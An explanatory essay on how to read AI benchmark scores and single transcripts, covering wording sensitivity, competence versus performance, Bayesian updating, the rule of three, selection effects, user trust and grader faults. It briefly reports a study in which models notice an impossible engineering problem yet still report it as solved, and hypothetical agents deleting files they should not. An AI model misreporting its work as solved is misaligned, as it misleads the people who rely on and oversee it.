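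The exam also doesn't show that models are worse than people at easy questions. At least three out of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8%, well below Astra's 97.8% on the whole set. Each rater made only one attempt, so the raters' scores don't measure how often a person would get 16 out of 16.

The failure rates also don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had already gotten wrong. A seed qualified only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four runs, and if reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. A model that answers a question correctly nine times in ten has a 34% chance of getting it wrong at least once in four runs, so a seed could qualify without exposing any consistent weakness. But the selection excluded questions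 that all five models always answered correctly, and these may well make up most of the easy questions people ask a chatbot.

The choice of those five models may also have affected the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, the exam tests more of Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses than OpenAI's, which might have helped OpenAI's models take first and second place on single answers. That is a reason not to read much into small differences between companies, though it wouldn't explain why any given model fails.

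Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. The company is now paying the public for new everyday questions that current models get wrong. Choosing questions this way can keep a benchmark difficult indefinitely, even while models fail ordinary questions less often.

### Most of the errors are visual

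About 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam were failures of visual perception. Faisal attributes 31% to misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% to miscounted objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less on these visual tasks than on text and symbols.

In October 2026, Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian released Humanity's Sixth Sense, a set of 522 questions about pictures and video clips, such as whether a car will fit through a gap between parked cars. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% and people scored 93.1%, according to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The testers reviewed more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94% to errors in perception and 5% to faulty logic. Longer reasoning didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

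Questions about pictures that are easy for people may be hard for models. A person who can solve a differential equation can also see which mug is steaming, since almost everyone learns to see long before they learn algebra. Models did not acquire their abilities in that order. At the start of 2026, models that scored above 90% on a test of expert knowledge did poorly on BabyVision, a set of puzzles that involve tracing lines and counting blocks, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. Most of the leading models scored below the average three-year-old on a short version of it.

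That still leaves about a quarter of the errors on Humanity's First Exam, and it doesn't explain why a model gets a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

### The same question in other words

When a model gets 15 answers out of 16 right, the wrong answer may be due to the wording of that particular variant or to chance. Two studies from the University of Maryland help to separate the two.

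*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) took questions from two factual knowledge benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks, and used GPT-4.1-mini to rephrase each one in several ways. The researchers discarded versions that were nearly identical to the original, then used two automatic checks to remove any that had changed its meaning. Thirteen models answered all the remaining versions, with random word choice switched off so that differences between answers would come from the phrasing.

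Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but results on individual questions changed far more. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wordings and when the researchers took its most frequent result for each question across all the wordings. Those two results differed on 23% of the questions, for example because the model was right on the original wording and wrong or evasive on most of the others, but the gains and losses happened to cancel out exactly.

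Stronger models were more consistent across versions of the same problem. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the tiny Qwen-3 0.6B got some versions right and others wrong for 48% of the problems, compared with 15% for GPT-4.1.

Errors in the rephrasing may account for some of that 15%. Eight models scored above 90% on the original GSM8K problems, and all eight lost between 4.3 and 6.3 points when the researchers averaged their scores over the different versions. Such different models would probably vary more in their sensitivity to wording. A simpler explanation is that about one version in twenty had dropped a number or muddled a condition. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of pairs, so the checks could have missed that many faulty versions. However, Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with stricter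 checks.

The follow-up, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), tested whether rewording a question changes answers beyond what chance would explain. It gave four models about 400 questions in seven wordings each, with five runs per wording and random word choice switched on. If wording had no effect, two answers to different wordings would disagree no more often than two answers to the same wording. Answers to different wordings disagreed more often in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B switched between right and wrong in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. The one exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, so its results could hardly vary.

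Evaluators usually compute pass^k, an estimate of reliability, by running one fixed prompt repeatedly. When the researchers instead spread five attempts over five wordings, the chance that all five would succeed fell by 0.5 to 11.3 points, and the chance of at least one success rose by 1.1 to 9.7 points. Repeating a single prompt therefore overstates how reliable a model will be for users who phrase the question in their own way, and understates the chance that someone willing to rephrase will get at least one correct answer.

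Question wording also matters to anyone who reads a single transcript. For about 15% of TruthfulQA questions, a typical model got the opposite result on the benchmark's own wording from the one it got on most other wordings. Someone reading one of those transcripts would see the model fail a question it usually gets right, or pass one it usually gets wrong.

Faghih and colleagues also looked at 118 pairs of models whose averages across wordings were within two points of each other. In about half of the pairs, one model was more likely to succeed on at least one of five wordings, while the other was more likely to succeed on all five. This is not very surprising when averages are so close. With two attempts, the chance of at least one success and the chance of two successes add up to twice the average, so if two models have equal averages, the one that is better on the first measure must be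 worse on the second by the same amount. The size of some of the gaps is more informative. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same average on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, but the older model was 10 points more likely to succeed on all five wordings and 9.3 points less likely to succeed on at least one.

All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The effect is probably much smaller for text in a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, judging by its results on Humanity's First Exam, although that exam doesn't measure wording separately.

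### Does the model lack the ability?

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what they actually do on a given occasion. For example, a person who misdials a phone number still knows how to read digits. Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in the 1960s. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), arguing that researchers were too quick to infer a lack of competence from a failure.

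Firestone's main point was that comparisons between people and machines should be fair. The two work under different limits, so the same test may measure different things in each. For instance, the human eye sees detail only at the centre of its view, whereas an image classifier receives the whole picture at one resolution. A machine that responds to a faint pattern no person could make out isn't necessarily worse at recognising objects. Firestone recommended comparing them only after putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

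For the steaming mugs, a tester could describe the picture to the model in words, listing each mug and whether it steams. If the model then counts correctly, it can count, and the problem is how it processes the image. The high share of visual errors suggests that many failures on Humanity's First Exam would turn out this way, as does the fact that the leading models solved every family at least once.

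That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, however. If the answer to a counting question is a number from one to six, a model that guesses at random has a 52% chance of being right at least once in four tries. One success in several attempts is good evidence of competence only when a lucky guess is very unlikely, as with a long proof or a working program.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis and colleagues, examines when success is evidence of competence. In human exams, examiners can't test a pupil on every possible use of a concept, so they ask a few questions that only people who understand it tend to get right. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) makes a similar point about the bar exam, which predicts whether a human candidate will make a competent lawyer because the knowledge needed to pass carries over to the job.

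Mancoridis and colleagues formally define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into correct and incorrect uses. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a keystone set is a set of questions that rules out all of them. A person who answers every question correctly must therefore have the right interpretation, but a model might not, because it can misunderstand the concept in ways people don't. Suppose pupils get prime numbers wrong in only two ways, by thinking that every odd number is prime or that 1 is. Asking whether 9 and 1 are prime would catch both errors. A model could answer both questions correctly and still call fourteen prime whenever the number is written as a word, which examiners wouldn't test for because pupils don't make that mistake.

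Passing a test designed for people doesn't prove that a model understands the material if models misunderstand in ways that people don't. To see whether they do, researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it or edit one, and they misclassified about a quarter of the examples they were shown. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, but then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

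Mancoridis and colleagues treat GPT-4o's explanation of the poem's rhyme scheme as a façade, because a person who could explain the scheme would not have filled the gap that way. Someone who follows Firestone would say that GPT-4o knew what a rhyme was, as it showed when it judged the word, but that this knowledge failed to guide its writing. The second reading seems more natural for this case. But if knowledge can fail to guide behaviour this easily, a correct explanation is weak evidence of what the model will do.

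Current models still show the same kind of split. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on pairs of engineering problems, one sound and one with a flaw that made it impossible to solve. Models can notice the flaw "yet still report it as solved", according to the study's full title. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three separate runs. It must have changed its verdict on at least six of them, and for those a single run would have been a poor guide to whether it could spot the flaw.

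Neither position explains all of the data. Under the Potemkin argument, a model has one fixed interpretation, right or wrong. That fits Sol's choice of the same bedroom 12 times out of 12, but not Terra's 20 changed answers to identical questions. The distinction between competence and performance explains Terra's changes more easily, since a model can know an answer and still get it wrong on one run. But it explains repeated lapses on the same kind of question less well. Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families of questions. If a model reliably fails one kind of question under ordinary conditions, it lacks the ability for a user's purposes, even if presenting the question differently would bring out the right answer.

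Firestone and Mancoridis and colleagues both object to reading a model's answer as if a person had given it, so their arguments are also less opposed than they first appear. Firestone warns against taking a failure as proof that a machine lacks an ability, while Mancoridis and colleagues warn against inferring an ability from a success. A childish mistake by an adult would suggest general incompetence, but the same mistake by a model with a 98% average mostly shows a weakness in that kind of task, and perhaps only with that wording.

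To find out how far the weakness extends, an evaluator has to run the item again, reword it and change its format. A failure that disappears on a second run needs a different remedy from one that persists. If the erratic model from the start of this section answers each question three times, the majority answer is used, and its errors are independent, its accuracy rises from 90% to 97%. The steady model stays at 90%, because it gets the same questions wrong all three times. Those questions need a different tool or a person to answer them.

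## How much should one transcript change the estimate?

Readers often have a single transcript, perhaps from a colleague or a social media post, that seems to contradict a published score, and they can't rerun the item to find out what the result means. How much the transcript should change their view depends first on exactly what they believed before reading it.

### Always, never, can and usually

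One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something always or never happens, but it is only weak evidence against a claim that something usually happens.

People rarely make clear which of these they mean when they talk about models. "The model refuses to help with weapons" sounds like a claim about every request, and a single transcript with usable instructions would refute that claim. If the speaker meant that the model refuses 99% of such requests, the transcript is one of the expected exceptions. An average score corresponds to a claim about what the model usually does. With a large k, pass^k comes close to measuring whether a model always succeeds, and pass@k comes close to measuring whether it can succeed at all.

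Most claims about capability are about what a model can or can't do, so a single transcript may settle an argument that no average could. One real success is enough to show that a model can find security holes in a web browser, and one proof of a new theorem refutes the claim that language models can't produce one. A lucky guess or a copied answer doesn't count. Showing that a model can find security holes also doesn't show how often it does, because the claim is true even if the model finds one in only 1 of 10,000 attempts.

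Whether a "never" claim or a "usually" claim matters depends on how the model is used. An attacker who can retry a request all day needs the model to comply only once. A developer who calls a model safe because it lacks some dangerous ability is therefore making a "never" claim, which one counterexample disproves. A firm that checks every invoice anyway only needs the model to be usually right, so one mistake shouldn't change its plans.

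### One more failure in a thousand runs

Suppose a model has passed 900 of 1,000 runs, and a new transcript shows a failure. The standard way to update a success rate is the beta-binomial model, which treats a person's earlier belief as if it were a number of imaginary runs. If the earlier belief was a pass rate of p₀ and it carries the weight of S runs, then after c passes and f failures

estimate = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

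*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses this formula as a standard for judging how people revise their beliefs about an AI system. An evaluator with no prior view might start with one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, which gives an estimate of 50% with the weight of two runs. After the 1,000 real runs, the estimate is 901/1,002, or 89.92%. The extra failure lowers it to 901/1,003, or 89.83%. That drop is about a tenth of a percentage point, while the standard error of the original score was almost a full point.

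The same update can be written as a step:

change = (result − current estimate) / (S + number of runs so far, including the new one),

where the result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Here the failure gives (0 − 0.8992)/1,003, or −0.09 points. A pass would have added only 0.01 points. Failures move the estimate nine times as far because the evaluator expected them about a ninth as often, so it is reasonable to pay more attention to a failure by a good model than to another success.

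Personal experience feels more persuasive than a benchmark because its denominator is smaller, so each result moves the estimate more. Someone who has tried the model ten times and seen nine passes has an estimate of 10/12, or 83%. One more failure lowers it to 10/13, or 77%, which is the right response if they know nothing else. If they also know the benchmark score, they should count it as earlier evidence, at less than full weight if their own tasks differ from the benchmark's. For example, if they treat a score of 90% as worth 50 runs of their own work, one failure lowers the estimate to 45/51, or 88%.

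A failure can also greatly change the estimate for a narrow class of tasks while hardly changing the overall rate. In the Portuguese invoice example, the model had passed three of four Portuguese tasks with scanned tables. With the same 50% starting belief, the estimate for that group is 4/6, or 67%. Another failure lowers it to 4/7, or 57%, a drop of almost ten points.

### The same transcript as evidence about the test

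The beta-binomial model assumes that every mark is correct, so it can't represent doubt about the grader. Some transcripts are mostly evidence about whether the grader is reliable.

Suppose one of the 900 passes turns out to be a run in which the agent submitted nothing at all. The reader now has two explanations to compare. Either the grader gives credit for empty answers, or it is sound and something rare happened, such as a fault that lost the answer after marking. Bayes' rule for comparing them is

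odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Say the reader gave the flaw a 5% chance beforehand, so the odds were 5 to 95. Say also that a transcript like this one is 200 times likelier if the grader has the flaw. The odds become 1,000 to 95, and the probability of the flaw is 1,000/1,095, or about 91%.

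The transcript also changes the estimated score. If the flaw would account for 60 of the 900 passes, the true score is 84% with the flaw and 90% without it. Before reading the transcript, the reader should expect a score of 0.05 × 84 + 0.95 × 90, or 89.7%. After reading it, the reader should expect about 84.5%. That drop of about five points is more than fifty times what an ordinary failure would cause, because the transcript makes many other marks doubtful.

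Both inputs are judgements, and the answer is sensitive to them. With a prior of 1% instead of 5%, the probability of the flaw is 67%. If the transcript merely looks odd and is only ten times more likely if the flaw exists, a 5% prior rises to 34%. A 34% probability would justify submitting an empty answer to see what the grader does, but not throwing out the score.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

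Many safety tests measure a failure rate of 0%. For example, an agent might complete 1,000 test runs without deleting anything it shouldn't. The usual formula for the standard error then gives zero too, even though 1,000 clean runs don't prove that a deletion is impossible.

A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean record very surprising. If each run has an independent probability p of a deletion, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

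(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so 1,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.3%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0, and from the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* explained this "rule of three" to doctors. In 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, did the same for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. It recommended the rule for more than 30 cases. At 30 cases the rule gives 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%, but at ten it gives 30% instead of 26%.

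Now suppose the agent deletes a folder in run 1,001. This refutes the claim that the agent never deletes folders, which the clean record had not supported anyway. The upper bound rises from 0.30% to about 0.47%. The beta-binomial estimate, starting from the same 50% belief as before, rises from 0.10% to 0.20%. The change is again a tenth of a percentage point, but it doubles the estimated rate, which matters a lot to a company with 200,000 sessions a month.

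With so few events, the starting belief matters more than it did for the 900 passes. Another common neutral prior, which starts with half an imaginary event and half an imaginary non-event, gives 0.05% after 1,000 clean runs, half the figure above. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting advice, and recommends putting real knowledge into the prior instead. If the previous version of the agent deleted files in 4 of 1,000 runs, an evaluator might count that evidence at half weight, as 2 in 500. The estimate after the 1,000 clean runs would then be 2/1,500, or 0.13%.

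The paper also warns against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate in later decisions. If two agents have no failures, one in 100 tests and the other in 1,000, their upper bounds are 3% and 0.3%, but that doesn't show the first is ten times as dangerous. A buyer who compared the bounds would mostly be comparing how much each agent had been tested.

Repeating a prompt adds less information than running a new one, as with Miller's clustered questions. If an evaluator's 1,000 runs use only 50 prompts, and the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the prompt, the effective n is closer to 50 and the bound is about 6%.

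### How the reader came across the transcript

The calculations so far have treated the transcript as a random draw, but most transcripts that people argue about are ones that someone searched for or shared because they were striking.

A correction for searching is straightforward if the searcher kept count. Take the empty answer that received a pass, and suppose such runs make up 1% of all runs if the grader has the flaw and 0.005% if it doesn't. For a transcript drawn at random, the likelihood ratio is 200, as before. But suppose a program searched 10,000 transcripts for anything of the kind. The right comparison is then between the chances that the search would find at least one, which is

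1 − (1 − q)^N,

where q is the rate of such transcripts and N is the number searched. With the flaw, a find is practically certain. Without it, the chance is still 39%. The likelihood ratio has shrunk from 200 to about 2.5, and a 5% prior rises to only 12%. If the reader had found the transcript among the first ten, the ratio would have stayed at about 190.

Reporting how many empty passes the search found is better still. A flawed grader should produce about 100 in 10,000 transcripts, and a sound one should produce none or one. If the whole search found exactly one, the grader almost certainly lacks this flaw, even though that transcript looks damning by itself.

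Often the reader had no particular fault in mind and just noticed something strange. A transcript can be strange in many ways, so N understates how much the reader searched. A simple remedy is to look for possible faults in one half of the transcripts and count cases in the other half. A random sample is useful even if it turns up no faults. By the rule of three, a reader who checks 30 randomly chosen passes and finds none marked wrongly can be fairly confident that at most a tenth of all the passes are faulty.

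Social media posts show a chatbot's failures without showing how many conversations it took to produce them. Suppose a chatbot gives an absurd answer once in 100,000 conversations and holds 50 million conversations a day. It would give 500 absurd answers a day, and if users posted one in fifty, ten new examples would appear daily. A version with a tenth of the error rate would still supply one a day, enough to sustain the impression that the chatbot is incompetent. Selection can also make models look better than they are. *The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the most widely discussed episodes of seemingly profound AI behaviour come from the extreme end of what models produce under favourable conditions. It cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3% of the world's population used generative AI in 2025, and infers that most people form their beliefs from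 such stories rather than from use.

Hindsight is another form of selection. After an agent has done damage, investigators who reread its earlier transcripts usually find something that looks like a warning. To know whether it was one, they also have to look at agents that did no damage. If an odd remark about permissions appears before 80% of incidents and in 70% of uneventful periods, it multiplies the odds of an incident by only about 1.14.

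A transcript that took 10,000 attempts to find still proves that the model can behave that way, just as one found on the first attempt would. Safety researchers dispute how much such demonstrations show about ordinary use.

### Broken legs

Sometimes a fact about one case should override the statistics. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody would stick with the 90% estimate, even though the formula would still give it because it has no term for broken legs.

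A single transcript can reveal a fact that makes the average uninformative for some tasks. If a firm reads one failed run and finds that its computers lack the program for opening scanned files, the model's 90% average is no longer useful for predicting how it will handle the firm's scanned invoices, and a larger benchmark would not help.

Meehl also warned that people find too many broken legs. When allowed to overrule a formula, they do so for reasons that feel as compelling as a fracture but predict far less. The evidence comes from 136 studies that compared expert judgement with simple formulas for predicting health and behaviour, including diagnoses, parole violations and success in training (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). The formula was clearly more accurate in 64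 studies, the experts were clearly more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A method counted as clearly more accurate if its advantage was at least roughly the size of 60% correct against 50%.

The experts lost even though, in most of the studies, they had all the information that went into the formula and more. The formula never had more information than the experts. In a 1943 study, counsellors interviewed students and read their test results and an eight-page personal record, then predicted their first-year grades. An equation using only an aptitude score and school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Training and experience made little difference to how well experts did against formulas.

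Another early study suggests a way to use human judgement without letting it decide the result. It compared psychiatric staff's predictions of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy with predictions from a scale that added up 30 ratings. The scale was right for about 81% of patients and the staff for about 45%. Yet many of the ratings were themselves impressions, some quite vague. People were useful for noticing and rating things about a patient, but the scale was better at combining those ratings.

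A transcript reader is in much the same position, with the score plus a detailed, vivid record of one case. But the studies compared predictions against recorded outcomes, whereas a transcript may show that the recorded outcome is wrong. No formula fitted to a grader's marks can detect that error. Meehl's warning applies best when a reader accepts the marks but still wants to depart from the rate, for instance because the model "seemed confused".

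A reader can check whether a feature of a transcript justifies overriding the aggregate estimate by counting how often it occurs in runs that passed. Features that look equally alarming in a single transcript may differ greatly in how well they predict failure. Suppose 10% of runs fail. If signs of confusion appear in 30% of failed runs and 25% of successful ones, a run with those signs has a 12% chance of failing, barely above the average. If a missing-program error appears in 20% of failed runs and 0.1% of successful ones, a run with that error has a 96% chance of failing.

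### What people infer from one answer

People rarely do any of these calculations. They see an answer and form an impression of what else the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these impressions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* and called the pattern the human generalization function.

Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw whether a model had answered a different question correctly, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two existing benchmarks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would cause a change, and used those more often. They collected 18,972 examples.

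The generalisations followed patterns that BERT could learn. Across 10,000 random pairs, it predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. As the step formula showed, a difference in that direction is reasonable for a model that people expect to do well. The bigger problem was which other questions people applied their conclusions to. In one case, people who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it would get a sum right, but it got the sum wrong. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, participants were quite good at the same exercise when a person had given the answers.

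Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can do worse because users overestimate it. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users quickly see that the first model is limited and give it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. They see the second model succeed at hard calculus and conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong. It still answers twice as many questions correctly as the first model, so whether users are worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

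To test real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's results while varying the cost of a mistake. If y is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and b is the person's belief that it will be right, the score for one question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where α is the weight on wrong answers. They averaged this over many questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. A given α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 that threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%. Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions in place of people's actual beliefs and compared eight models:

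| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the low threshold and the worst at the high one, while the small Alpaca went from worst to best. The reversal is real, but the difference behind it is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong, and the rescaling removes GPT-4's advantage of getting fewer wrong. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it gets wrong, only a point or two more than they would give Alpaca on its own failures, so GPT-4's mistakes were only slightly harder to predict.

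Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed that people generalise badly because they assume that what is hard for people is hard for AI. On that assumption, failing an easy question should lower the estimate of an AI's ability much more than failing a hard one. The researchers tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its results did not correlate with how hard people found the problems. Failing an easy problem was therefore no more informative than failing a hard one, but participants predicting its performance still lost more confidence after it failed an easy one.

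The mistake persisted with practice in another experiment, where participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which would have solved 72% if the two kinds were equally common. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and a chatty manner, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

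A field experiment showed parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were equally useless, but some were understandable mistakes that a person might make, and others were bizarre. When asked which car seat to buy, for example, a person might mistakenly explain where to install it, but a discussion of baby food brands would be bizarre. The bizarre answers lowered parents' confidence in the chatbot by 80% more than the understandable ones did, even though the chatbot was highly accurate overall.

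Later experiments support parts of this account. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people use an AI system to make diagrams, and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People used the system less when they saw more errors. But errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, contrary to what Dreyfuss and Raux's theory suggests. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the effect is absent, and the experiment measured use rather than belief. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that errors on easy tasks always reduce trust more than errors on hard ones.

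*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's reactions with the beta-binomial formula. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether it was correct and estimated the chance that the next one would be. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required. For someone who starts at 60% with the weight of ten runs, a failure should lower the estimate by 5.5 points, but half that adjustment would lower it by less than three.

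That average combines two different reactions. When Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that 67.3% of the reports didn't change after feedback. Those that did change moved by close to the amount the formula required. Some of the unchanged reports may reflect rounding or tired participants rather than a failure to learn, and looking only at the reports that changed makes the response seem stronger. But the pattern suggests that many people ignore most individual results and react fully to a few.

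The same participants carried their impressions from one task to the next. Each extra ten points of confidence at the end of one task raised their confidence at the start of another by about three points. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error, because the assistant's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another. Real models' scores on different subjects tend to rise together, so some carry-over would be sensible outside the experiment, but people may carry over too much. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people assume an AI system's abilities are closely linked even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

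In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical records of past predictions and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A record with more successes raised people's expectations most when they thought a human had made the predictions. Yet in the four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), people generalised more broadly from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and couldn't learn from its mistakes. These results are compatible if people learn too little from a record about how often one system succeeds, but apply what they learn to too many other tasks and systems.

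None of these later experiments repeated Vafa and colleagues' comparison of strong and weak models using 2026 models, so it is unclear whether stronger models still mislead people more about where they will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if users can't tell where it is reliable. In the earlier example of 1,000 office tasks, every failure was among the scanned tables. If a firm abandoned the model after seeing it get one scanned table wrong, it would lose the 880 other tasks that the model would have done correctly. If it instead handed over every task after seeing one typed table done correctly, it would get all 100 failures.

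## What if the transcript shows that the grader was wrong?

A reader who finds a mismarked run can correct that mark, but the same grader fault has often affected other runs. In 2025 and 2026, several evaluators traced such faults through whole benchmarks. Some scores changed a lot, and the corrected scores were nearly always higher. This could be because graders are too strict with strong models, or because evaluators mostly read runs marked as failures.

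### From 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper in computer science, social science or medicine. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. A Princeton team runs the test for its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. About a week later the team reported a score of 95% and explained the change in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post.

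| Setup for Claude Opus 4.5 | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent | 19 of 45 | 42% |
| Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| Claude Code, after corrections to the marking | 42 of 44 | 95% |

Most of the rise came from the scaffold. The team had built CORE-Agent to compare models on equal terms, but when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, it passed 16 more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved, from 44% to 62%, while the older Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The drop was only four tasks, with one run in each scaffold, so it may be due to chance. The team wasn't sure why the newer models gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned them to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

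The increase from 78% to 95% came from checking the tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed. Part of the problem was how the grader handled numbers. The team had run each task by hand three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which one more run should fall. With three runs, that range extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean. If the runs gave 71.2, 71.5 and 71.8, the grader would accept anything from about 70.0 to 73.0. But if the code gave exactly 71.5 every time, the standard deviation was zero and the grader accepted only that exact value. An agent with a correct answer then failed if its result differed in a distant decimal place.

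Other tasks were so loosely worded that a reasonable reading led to an answer the grader rejected. In all, these faults affected eight tasks, and the team judged Opus 4.5's answers to all eight correct. Going by the published scores, this added only seven passes, so the grader had presumably passed one of the eight already. The team removed a ninth task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. The two remaining failures were genuine and involved conflicts between software packages and picking out the relevant results.

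Nobody had noticed these faults when the benchmark was new, because the best agents then scored about 20%, and a grader that rejects correct answers only lowers the scores of agents that give them. If the fault affects eight of the 44 tasks (18%), regardless of difficulty, an agent that really solves 20% of the tasks loses under four points, and about 4% of its recorded failures are marking errors. An agent that really solves 95% loses 17 points, and marking errors make up more than three quarters of its recorded failures. Strong agents also find valid methods that the designers didn't expect, as Opus 4.5 often did.

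The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists both 77.78% and 95.5% for Opus 4.5, but no hand-checked score for any other model. Sonnet 4.5 is second with 62%, and would have about 80% if regrading had added seven passes to its total as well. The fair comparison is therefore 78% against 62%, since 95% against 62% compares a corrected score with an uncorrected one.

### Half of an airline benchmark

In the airline part of *τ-bench*, an agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings in a database and follows a written company policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined the results of 13 agents on its 50 tasks. The average pass^5 (success on all five runs) was 20.8%.

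They started with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that stronger agents failed relatively often. They used these to write a rubric, had two AI models apply it to the transcripts, and checked the results by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and in one of these the customer confused the direction of the flight. The other eight had faults in the database, the tools or the grader, such as a reservation whose flight date didn't match the database.

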